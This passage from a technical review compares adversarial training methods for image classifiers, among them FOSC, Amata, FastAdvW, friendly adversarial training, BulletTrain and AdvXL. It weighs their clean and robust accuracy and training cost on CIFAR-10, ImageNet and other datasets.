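| Eight-layer network | FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
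| Wide ResNet | Constant PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The FOSC schedule gained 2.4 points under PGD-20 on the small network and 2.9 on the large one, but at most 0.9 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also raised clean accuracy by almost six points on the small network but lowered it by more than two on the large one. The figures for constant PGD on the large network match those Mądry's group published, so small differences in training may explain part of the gap on that network. The advantage shrank when the researchers trained and tested with smaller budgets, down to 2/255. They expected this, because the loss is easier to maximise within a smaller budget.

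They also proved a convergence bound. If the loss is smooth and curves downwards everywhere within the budget, and every attack has a FOSC score of at most δ, then the average squared gradient of the training objective over T updates is at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L²_θx δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the updates, Δ is the distance of the starting loss from its minimum, L and L_θx bound how fast the gradients change, and μ is the minimum curvature. Longer training shrinks the term with T but does not change the term with δ, so a poor attack limits how closely training can approach a stationary point. This supports using strong attacks near the end, but gives no reason to expect weak ones to help at the start.

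An independent comparison found a smaller gain. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with constant PGD-10 and with the FOSC schedule. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.31% with constant PGD-10 and 47.75% with FOSC, but accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was lower with FOSC, at 47.70% compared with 51.73%. The FOSC schedule also took 13% longer. Stopping the attack early on some images saves little time if the rest of the batch still needs more steps.

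### Amata: more steps and shorter ones

Amata sets the attack strength in advance, so it needs no measurements during training. In epoch t of T, the number of steps and their length are

Kₜ = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T and αₜ = τ/Kₜ

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues raised the number of steps, K, from 2 to 10 and set τ, the total distance of the steps, to 20/255. Training begins with two steps of 10/255, uses six steps of about 3.3/255 halfway through and ends with ten steps of 2/255. The initial steps are longer than the budget of 8/255, so if the attack begins at the original image, clipping makes the first step identical to plain FGSM. If the gradient for a pixel value then changes sign, the second step moves that value's perturbation from 8/255 to −2/255, or from −8/255 to 2/255.

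Ye and colleagues derive this pattern from optimal control theory, which studies how to choose settings over time to balance a result against its cost. Their worked example has one weight θ and one input x:

ℓ(θ, x) = θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1)

The worst input is x = θ, which leaves a loss of θ²/2, so training moves θ towards zero and the loss curves more sharply in x. A single raw-gradient step reaches the worst input exactly if its multiplier is (θ² + 1)/2, which falls from 5 to 0.5 as θ goes from 3 to 0. Keeping the total distance τ = αK constant then requires ten times as many steps. The example is a good argument for shortening the steps during training, but a weaker one for adding more, because one step of the right length already finds the maximum.

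The CIFAR-10 results favour the schedule.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 6,913 s |
| Constant PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 s |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 s |

Amata averages six attack steps per batch, so it makes seven passes, 64% of the eleven that PGD-10 makes. Its measured time was 62% of PGD-10's. The schedule also helps when training stops early, since Amata first exceeded 45% robust accuracy after 3,045 seconds, compared with 6,944 seconds for PGD-10.

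On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, Ye and colleagues raised K from 10 to 20 and cut training time by about 30%. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% for constant PGD-20. On ImageNet, they applied the same idea to "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times, by raising the number of repeats from two to four. The model reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes instead of 1,318. After full training, its accuracy under PGD-50 was 31.0%, compared with 31.3% without the schedule.

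These tests show that Amata can save time with little loss of robustness, but they can't establish that the order of the attacks matters without a constant attack that uses the same total computation, such as PGD-6 on CIFAR-10. The closest comparison is on MNIST, where Amata raised K from 5 to 40, an average of 22.5. It reached 91.47% robust accuracy in 698 seconds, compared with 85.23% in 567 seconds for PGD-20 and 90.56% in 1,086 seconds for PGD-40. Amata's advantage over PGD-20 is larger than the small difference in computation would suggest, but MNIST is much easier than the other datasets.

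### FastAdvW: PGD only at the end

Li and colleagues reduced the PGD phase much further. They thought Wang, Ma and colleagues had used FGSM for only a few epochs because longer FGSM training might collapse. FastAdv+ removes this limit, so FastAdvW trains with FastAdv+ for 70 epochs and then switches to PGD-10.

The timing of the switch to PGD depended on the learning rate, which dropped at epochs 50 and 75. Robust accuracy usually peaks a few epochs after a drop and then declines through robust overfitting. Starting PGD at epoch 70 gave the model a few epochs to adapt before the drop at 75. Early stopping ended training at epoch 78, after fewer than ten epochs of PGD.

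When both phases used a budget of 8/255, FastAdvW was more robust than FastAdv+ but still showed robust overfitting later. Li and colleagues suspected that random-start FGSM was too strong for the early phase, so they halved its budget to 4/255 and kept 8/255 for PGD. This raised robust accuracy on validation images, and the final results appear to come from this version. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over five runs.

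| Dataset and network | Constant PGD | FastAdvW | Time in minutes, PGD and FastAdvW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 83.43% / 51.74% | 83.18% / 53.09% | 166 and 41 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 85.27% / 54.10% | 85.91% / 55.13% | 998 and 238 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 61.92% / 26.60% | 61.01% / 28.88% | 1,014 and 257 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.34% / 21.62% | 46.73% / 21.82% | 2,100 and 592 |

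The measured training time is close to what the number of passes predicts. FastAdvW runs 70 epochs of FGSM, which take 140 passes over the training set, and eight epochs of PGD-10, which take 88, for a total of 228. Constant PGD-10 needs 858 passes for the same 78 epochs, so FastAdvW should take about 27% as long. The measured share was between 24% and 28%, although the comparison is inexact because of early stopping at different epochs and the robustness checks in FastAdv+.

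On CIFAR-10, FastAdvW's robust accuracy was more than a point higher than constant PGD's with both networks. On Tiny ImageNet the difference was 0.2 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The 2.3-point gain on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that the schedule helps, because even random-start FGSM beat the PGD baseline there.

Comparing the method with FastAdv+ shows more clearly what the short PGD phase adds. Robust accuracy rose by 4.7 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 4.1 on the larger one, but by only 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Training the smaller CIFAR-10 network took only 12 minutes longer. Some of these gains may also come from halving the early budget. As with FastAdv+, there are no AutoAttack scores, and testing with AutoAttack could narrow or reverse the one-point advantage over constant PGD.

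### How much comes from the smaller early budget?

FastAdvW changes both the attack and its budget during the first 70 epochs. To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD throughout, using a budget of 4/255 for 70 epochs and 8/255 afterwards.

| Early phase, 70 epochs | Late phase | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 83.43% | 51.74% |
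| PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 83.11% | 52.14% |
| Repaired FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 83.18% | 53.09% |

The smaller budget alone raised robust accuracy by 0.40 points, not much more than the variation between runs. FastAdvW scored another 0.95 points higher with the same pair of budgets. Early FGSM therefore did better than early PGD even at equal budgets, which fits the view that strong early attacks do some harm. There is no final test score for FastAdvW with 8/255 in both phases, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the smaller budget and how much from using FGSM early. The smaller budget may help FGSM more than PGD by making collapses rarer.

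A large budget can also slow early training for reasons unrelated to the choice of attack. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that a linear classifier learns nothing if the budget is too large. The case of two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, shows why. An attacker can lower the correct class's margin, y w·x, by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

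log( 1 + exp( −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁ ) )

If the weights start at zero and grow in the direction w, the average loss initially changes at a rate of ½(ε‖w‖₁ − average of y w·x). When ε is large enough, this rate is positive in every direction, so any growth in the weights increases the loss. The best classifier then has zero weights and gives the same answer for every image.

The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw a similar stall in the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients for the weights were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values and the training error fell more slowly. In narrow networks, a whole layer could stop responding to any image, making the network's output constant.

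Their remedy is to increase the budget gradually while keeping the number of PGD steps fixed. The simplest version raises ε linearly to the target. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, this increased accuracy under a 100-step Auto-PGD attack from 42.74% to 44.31% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On a VGG network, robust accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, but clean accuracy rose from 71.75% to 76.44%. When they reset the budget and learning rate twice during training and combined three saved models, the gradual increase added about half a point on the ResNet-18. The 1.6-point gain without resets was measured on the final weights after 200 epochs, so less robust overfitting may explain part of it. Li and colleagues used early stopping and gained less.

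The problem is worse at larger budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that training from random weights at large budgets did not reduce the adversarial loss enough, even on the training images. Starting from the weights of a model trained on a smaller budget solved this. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also trains at half the budget for the initial epochs, because it later gives some images more than the usual budget. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs, reports that gradients were smallest in the early epochs and that strengthening the perturbations during training improved accuracy.

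Reducing the budget and reducing the number of steps weaken an attack in different ways. FGSM at 8/255 still uses the whole budget, so as long as the loss is almost linear, it is about as hard for the model as PGD. A schedule that only switches from FGSM to PGD therefore shouldn't do much to prevent the stall that Liu and colleagues describe.

### Could the early epochs use clean images?

If early attacks matter so little, it may be possible to drop them. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020), Gupta, Dube and Verma train on clean images first and then switch to PGD-10. They based this on a test of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. They attacked checkpoints saved during training and showed the perturbed images to the final model, which classified those from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Only the images made from checkpoints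 saved around the first learning-rate drop or later fooled it much more often.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that early adversarial examples contribute little to the final model. The test doesn't establish that, since training on the old perturbations may be what made the model resist them. They also ran a better test, which compared training with and without the early attacks. They switched from clean images to PGD at several points, with the learning rate first dropping after epoch 100. Every switch between epochs 55 and 85 produced a model at least as robust as one trained with PGD throughout, while switching at epoch 102 or 120 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. They attribute the damage to the lower learning rate, which leaves the model less able to adapt to the new examples. FastAdvW also starts PGD before a learning-rate drop.

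The method switches to the stronger attack automatically, once the training loss is within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. The table compares its clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD-10 and training time with those of constant PGD-10 training.

| Dataset and network | Constant PGD | Clean, then PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 86.8% / 48.5%, 14.7 h | 87.9% / 49.7%, 7.8 h |
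| The same, with early stopping | 87.1% / 49.2%, 10.9 h | 87.9% / 53.6%, 4.1 h |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8% / 37.0%, 2.5 h | 72.8% / 40.4%, 1.6 h |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.0% / 40.6%, 1.9 h | 69.9% / 41.1%, 0.9 h |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, early stopping | 73.2% / 42.3%, 5.0 h | 72.2% / 41.6%, 1.8 h |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.2% / 15.2%, 6.9 h | 46.6% / 15.2%, 4.0 h |

Starting on clean examples cut training time by roughly 40% to 65% in most cases, with similar or better robustness. But the baselines are weak. The ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached at most 40.6% accuracy under PGD-10, whereas Li and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 reached 51.74% under the stronger PGD-50. A better baseline might remove the apparent gains in robustness, though the time savings would remain.

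No published test compares clean and FGSM starts with all else equal. Using clean images for FastAdvW's first 70 epochs would halve the computation in that phase and cut the total from 228 passes to 158. That saving would disappear if the model then needed more than six extra epochs of PGD. It might need them, because a cleanly trained model has almost no robust accuracy when the final phase begins, while a repaired FGSM model already resists PGD fairly well. Training times for the early-stopped Wide-ResNet imply about 85 clean epochs followed by 30 of PGD, far more PGD than FastAdvW uses. But robust accuracy rose quickly after each switch, and Gupta and colleagues did not look for the shortest PGD phase that would work. Early FGSM may therefore save time by shortening the PGD phase, but there is no good evidence that it produces a more robust final model than starting with clean images.

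### Weak-to-strong training on a billion images

Much larger experiments provide a more controlled test of when attack strength matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a two-stage method for vision transformers. By default, the long first stage uses 112 by 112 pixel images and PGD-1 with a step of 4/255, and the much shorter second stage uses 224 by 224 pixel images and PGD-3. The smaller images reduce the computation for each pass by about 75%, and PGD-1 takes two passes per batch instead of the four that PGD-3 takes.

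The researchers varied the number of attack steps in one stage while keeping the other at its default. They trained ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet for 200 epochs and then for 20 more at full resolution.

| First stage | Second stage | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | PGD-3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| PGD-2 | PGD-3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| PGD-3 | PGD-3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| PGD-1 | PGD-2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
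| PGD-1 | PGD-1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Using PGD-3 from the beginning doubled the computation of the first stage, lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and left robust accuracy unchanged. This supports the view that early PGD mainly wastes computation, although it might still harm robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, which is twice the one used here. Using PGD-3 at the end raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points over PGD-1, and most of that gain came with the second step. The strength of the final attack therefore matters much more than that of the earlier ones, even though the final stage is only a tenth as long.

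The stronger attack accounted for only a small part of the second stage's benefit. Before that stage, the model had 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. Full-resolution training with PGD-1 alone raised this to 50.6%, and the extra attack steps added another 1.9 points.

For their largest models, Wang, Li and colleagues used PGD-2 in the first stage and trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images. A transformer with a billion parameters reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from a previous best of 59.6%. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Training took about 12 times the computation of the earlier record, and the researchers estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times that amount. The schedule made training at this scale practical, but the record doesn't measure how much the schedule adds to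 robustness, because the model and dataset were both far larger than before.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. Training has three stages, with PGD-2 at 112 by 112 pixels, PGD-3 at 224 and PGD-4 at 336. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images without training on ImageNet labels, and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model scored 42.5% under attack. That model had ordinary CLIP training first, then adversarial training on ImageNet. The gap can't be attributed to this clean start alone, because ΔCLIP was also larger and had adversarial training on a much larger dataset.

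Clean starts had a clearer limit in LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images, where the late adversarial phase worked only if the image model was already robust. When the researchers added adversarial training to LLaVA, it failed completely with an ordinary CLIP model but worked with ΔCLIP.

Once the image-processing part of a multi-modal model is robust, other early training stages may not need attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the captioning score under a strong attack was 42.0 with adversarial training in both stages and 43.5 with it only in the later stage, so the extra computation brought no benefit.

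*DAC-LoRA* (2025) also uses FOSC, with a threshold that falls during training, when adapting a model to a new task from a few examples. It starts each attack with the fewest PGD steps and reruns it with more until the FOSC score is low enough for the current stage of training. This is meant to avoid attacks that are stronger than the model can usefully learn from. Repeating the attack can use up some of the time that the weaker attacks save, a problem Ye and colleagues also found with the original FOSC schedule.

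## Does giving some examples a weaker attack protect clean accuracy?

Some methods vary the attack from image to image, rather than from epoch to epoch as schedules such as FastAdvW do, so one batch can contain strongly attacked, weakly attacked and clean images. In published tests, these methods typically gained one to three points of clean accuracy over constant PGD and lost little robustness under PGD attacks. Few of the tests used AutoAttack, though, and some of the gain may come from training on clean images.

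### Why strong attacks cost clean accuracy

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to "cross-over mixture". The later layers of a trained classifier group images of the same class together, and the final layer separates the groups. A strong attack can push an image of a bird deep into the region where the network places deer. Its label is still "bird", so the network has to learn that some points among the clean deer are birds. The network either needs a more complicated decision boundary or loses some accuracy on clean images.

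To look for this mixing, the researchers trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, then added attacked versions. They plotted the seventh layer's outputs in two dimensions. The two classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed for PGD-20 images, and only slightly mixed when each attack stopped at the model's first error. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an attack succeeds by making a bird look like a deer to the network. The plots therefore don't prove that mixing causes the loss of clean accuracy.

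Larger budgets should cause more mixing. On a ResNet-18, ordinary PGD training had lower clean accuracy than training with early-stopped attacks, and the gap widened as the training budget grew. Above a budget of about 15/255, ordinary PGD training also lost much of its robustness, while the early-stopped version still worked. But the early stall that Liu and colleagues found at large budgets could also explain this result, since stopping attacks early would ease the stall too.

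The images don't seem to force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that different classes in common datasets usually lie more than 2ε apart. At that distance, the permitted perturbations of two images from different classes never overlap, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

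### Stopping soon after the first error

Zhang and colleagues' method, friendly adversarial training, limits how far an attack can go past the decision boundary. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start at the clean image, with a maximum of K steps and an allowance of τ extra steps.
2. If the model classifies the current image correctly, take a PGD step.
3. If the model is wrong and some of the allowance remains, use up one extra step and take it.
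4. If the model is wrong and the allowance is gone, stop and train on the current image.

Suppose there are two classes, the correct class scores 1.5 higher than the other, and each attack step lowers this lead by 1 until the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget after five steps. The model makes its first error after two steps, when the lead is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. With τ = 0, the attack stops there. With τ = 1, it takes one more step and the loss is 1.70. With ordinary PGD-10, the loss is 3.53. If the lead had started at 6, the model would never have made an error, and the attack would have used all ten steps.

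Images that the model already misclassifies receive only τ steps, so with τ = 0 they stay clean. An untrained ten-class network misclassifies about 90% of images, so training with τ = 0 begins on mostly clean data. The attacks then grow longer without a preset schedule. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose throughout training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell.

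The justification for the method is an upper bound on the robust error rate. An image counts as one error whether the model is barely wrong or very wrong, so the smallest loss among its misclassified versions is enough for the bound. Using the smallest loss gives a tighter bound than using the largest, but it doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new images.

The table shows results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, tested against perturbations of up to 8/255. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty, weighted by β, when an attack changes the model's predictions. MART increases a similar penalty for images that are hard for the model to classify.

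| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| Friendly MART, trained at 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |

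At a training perturbation budget of 8/255, the friendly versions gained between 1.7 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy, and their PGD-20 accuracy changed by less than a point. But friendly MART lost 1.4 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so PGD-20 may not show all of the lost robustness. Doubling the training perturbation budget eliminated the plain friendly version's clean-accuracy gain but raised its robustness. The PGD baseline comes from the FOSC comparison, so the same caveat about differences in training applies.

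These runs started with τ = 0 and increased it during training. In separate runs with a constant τ, clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2. Lower values of τ also require fewer gradient computations, but as with the FOSC schedule, this saves time only if the program removes finished images from the batch.

### Spending more steps near the decision boundary

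*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was designed mainly to save computation. It divides each batch into three groups: outliers, which the model misclassifies even without an attack; boundary examples, which the model classifies correctly only without an attack; and robust examples, which the model classifies correctly even under attack.

To find out which group of examples needs the attack, they trained on MNIST and left one group at a time unattacked. The baseline, which used seven PGD steps for every image, reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on boundary examples, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%. It reached 89.2% without attacks on robust examples, and was one point above the baseline without attacks on outliers.

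BulletTrain predicts the groups from the clean images, because attacking every image to sort them would use the computation it is trying to save. It uses the variance of the class probabilities, which for ten classes ranges from 0, when all are equal, to 0.09, when the model is certain. It treats misclassified images as outliers. Among the rest, those with the highest variance count as robust, and their share of the batch is set to 80% of the model's recent robust accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, 48% of the batch counts as robust.

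Boundary examples then get ten PGD steps, robust examples get zero to two longer steps, and outliers get none. In one TRADES run, the groups made up 28%, 54% and 18% of the images. With two steps for robust examples, the average cost was

0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 + 1 ≈ 4.9

passes per image, compared with 11 for PGD-10.

| Training | Steps for robust examples | Clean | PGD-20 | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
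| TRADES | 10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | – |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 2 | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2 times |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 0 | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7 times |
| MART | 10 | 84.17% | 57.39% | – |
| MART with BulletTrain | 2 | 86.60% | 58.74% | 1.9 times |
| MART with BulletTrain | 1 | 87.12% | 58.11% | 2.1 times |

Two-step TRADES also had nearly the same accuracy as ordinary TRADES under PGD-100 with ten restarts (54.32% compared with 54.33%). Removing the attack on robust examples lowered robustness by more than four points, so even a light attack on them is useful.

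Hua and colleagues also compared BulletTrain with TRADES run with the same small number of steps on every image. TRADES with two steps gave 85.43% clean and 50.56% robust accuracy. BulletTrain, with three steps for boundary examples and two for robust ones, reached 86.66% and 55.93% at the same measured speed. This suggests that it matters which images get more steps. But TRADES reached only 54.45% robust accuracy even with five steps per image, so step lengths or other training details may account for part of the difference.

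In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of each batch and test two ways of choosing that quarter. The first selects images with probability proportional to 1/|margin|, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. This favours images that the model gets barely right or barely wrong. The second favours images whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. Both methods attack the chosen images with PGD-10 and add a weighted clean loss over the whole batch to the training loss.

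| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on a quarter, chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| PGD on a quarter, chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |

Choosing which images to attack by margin gave ten points more robustness than choosing at random, and slightly more than attacking every image. However, the PGD baseline is weak, and a model trained only on clean images kept 11.55% accuracy under the same attack, when such models usually fall close to zero at this budget. Ye, Wang and Bhandare report no AutoAttack scores. The random version also had lower clean accuracy than full PGD training, which is hard to explain given its extra clean loss. Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, although the paper describes the saving as nearly twofold and a count of passes predicts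 about 66%.

### Which images can take a weaker attack?

Friendly training and BulletTrain both improve clean accuracy, but they treat images in nearly opposite ways.

| Image | Friendly training | BulletTrain | Selection by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | τ steps | None | Ten steps if chosen; likely only for near misses |
| Correct, but fails quickly under attack | A few steps | Ten steps | Ten steps if chosen; likely |
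| Correct even under attack | All ten steps | Zero to two steps | Ten steps if chosen; less likely |

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They weakened the attack only on images that the model classified correctly when clean but misclassified under an attack with at most a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbations of these images to that tenth, or to zero, hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. The same reduction for all other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness.

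This may not be evidence against BulletTrain, because the two groups define boundary examples differently. Hua and colleagues include any correctly classified image that becomes misclassified under some perturbation within the full budget. Most of these images probably withstand an attack limited to a tenth of that budget, so Wang, Ye and colleagues would also give them the full attack. The results are compatible if the weakest attacks go to images that are misclassified after very small perturbations and the strongest to those that need perturbations closer to the full budget.

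A poor choice can greatly reduce robustness, as two other methods show. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, while MMA sets the size of each perturbation according to the image's distance from that boundary. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled, GAIRAT had 37.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and MMA had 37.20%, compared with 49.89% for PGD training with weight averaging. MMA's clean accuracy was two points higher than that of PGD training.

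Their own method weakens the attack on examples near the decision boundary and adds a term that makes predictions consistent across altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. An earlier method with only a consistency term reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% AutoAttack accuracy, so the weaker attacks may have contributed little.

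### Mixing clean and PGD images

A simpler way to protect clean accuracy is to leave some images unattacked without choosing them carefully. Kannan and colleagues reported that training on clean images together with their PGD versions worked better than training on PGD examples alone. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) compared half-clean batches with fully attacked ones. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack, with budgets of 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other datasets.

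| Dataset | No PGD | Half PGD | All PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 88.2% | 98.9% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 7.3% | 65.7% / 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% / 0.4% | 46.3% / 9.4% | 41.2% / 16.3% |

Including clean images in training batches raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points without a measurable loss of robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by five points but lowered robust accuracy by seven points under a 400-step attack. Under a ten-step attack, robust accuracy was nearly the same for half-clean batches (25.1%) and fully attacked ones (25.5%).

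Clean images can help even more when a model struggles to fit attacked ones. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained a network on MNIST using noisy one-step attacks. Making half of each batch clean, instead of training only on attacked images, raised clean accuracy from 84% to 96% and accuracy under PGD from 58% to 67%. Clean accuracy of 84% is very low for MNIST, so the gain may be smaller for a model that already fits its training data well.

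Kannan and colleagues reached their 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet by adding adversarial logit pairing to mixed batches, which alone reached 3.9%. Logit pairing penalises differences between the model's class scores (logits) for a clean image and for its attacked version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 PGD steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

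Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a second released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%. They point out that Engstrom's group had tested a model trained with pairing but without PGD examples in its classification loss, whereas the original paper mainly recommended using both. When they trained models with both on Tiny ImageNet, pairing raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% if half the training images were clean, but only from 16.3% to 16.5% if all were attacked. They were unsure whether even these gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface that hindered the attack. The later attacks discredit the large gains claimed for pairing, but not the use of clean images alongside PGD examples.

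### FGSM and PGD in the same batch

Few controlled tests put FGSM and PGD examples in the same batch. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (2020) uses both attacks in meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to new tasks, but its aim is to reduce the data needed for robustness. Kurakin and colleagues varied the share of attacked images in a batch, using only one-step attacks. Attacking more than half of the images did not significantly improve robustness to the one-step attack and lowered clean accuracy by up to a percentage point.

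The closest test is the version of BulletTrain for MART that gives robust examples a single attack step. That step is 1.7ε long, so if it starts at the clean image, clipping turns it into plain FGSM. On average, 44% of the images got this step, 29% got PGD-10 and 27% stayed clean. The model reached 58.11% accuracy under PGD-20, whereas MART with random-start FGSM on every image collapsed to 0.20%. PGD on less than a third of the images may be enough to keep one-step training stable, but the clean images may also have helped.

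A controlled test would need to match both computation and the share of clean images. A batch split evenly between FGSM and PGD-10 averages 6.5 passes per image, so the fair comparisons are using PGD-5 on every image, which takes six passes, and PGD-6, which takes seven. A batch split between clean images and PGD-10 would show whether the FGSM examples add anything. No published experiment seems to include these comparisons.

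### Weaker attacks, clean data or collapse?

Clean accuracy can rise because the attacks are weaker, because training includes more clean images, or because robustness has collapsed and the test attack has missed it. Many methods combine the first two. For example, friendly training with τ = 0 leaves misclassified images clean, and MOAT includes whole epochs of clean training.

In friendly training, every image gets at least one attack step once τ is at least 1, so raising τ further changes only the strength of the attack. Clean accuracy still fell as τ rose above 2, which is good evidence that weaker attacks protect clean accuracy even when every image is attacked.

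The TRADES loss already includes every clean image, so BulletTrain adds no clean data to it, and the one-point gain in clean accuracy with two-step attacks must come from attacking less. Lowering β also trades robustness for clean accuracy. With β = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy. A straight line between the results for β = 1 and β = 6 gives about 54.7% robust accuracy at BulletTrain's clean accuracy of 85.89%, while BulletTrain reached 56.35%. The true trade-off may curve above that line, so intermediate values of β could match BulletTrain's accuracy, though not its speed.

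The largest gains in clean accuracy can come from a collapse in robustness. TRADES with random-start FGSM reached 93.94% clean accuracy, nine points above ordinary TRADES, but only 4.48% under PGD-20. PGD-20 was enough to expose that failure, but detecting the seven-point loss on Tiny ImageNet took a much longer attack. The published results for friendly training, BulletTrain and selective PGD do not include AutoAttack.

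## Have better one-step methods made multi-step attacks unnecessary?

At a budget of 8/255, the best one-step methods now reach nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy as weight-averaged PGD training, in about a third to a half of the time. But they tend to have lower clean accuracy, and several collapse when the budget or the network gets larger. The broadest comparison of fast methods includes no schedule that mixes FGSM with PGD, so it can't show whether the new methods are better than mixing.

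### Larger noise and aligned gradients

In random-start FGSM, the noise and the gradient step share one budget, so more noise leaves less room for the step. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as a change to the training image instead of a part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and leaves out the clipping:

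δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), with every entry of η between −2ε and 2ε

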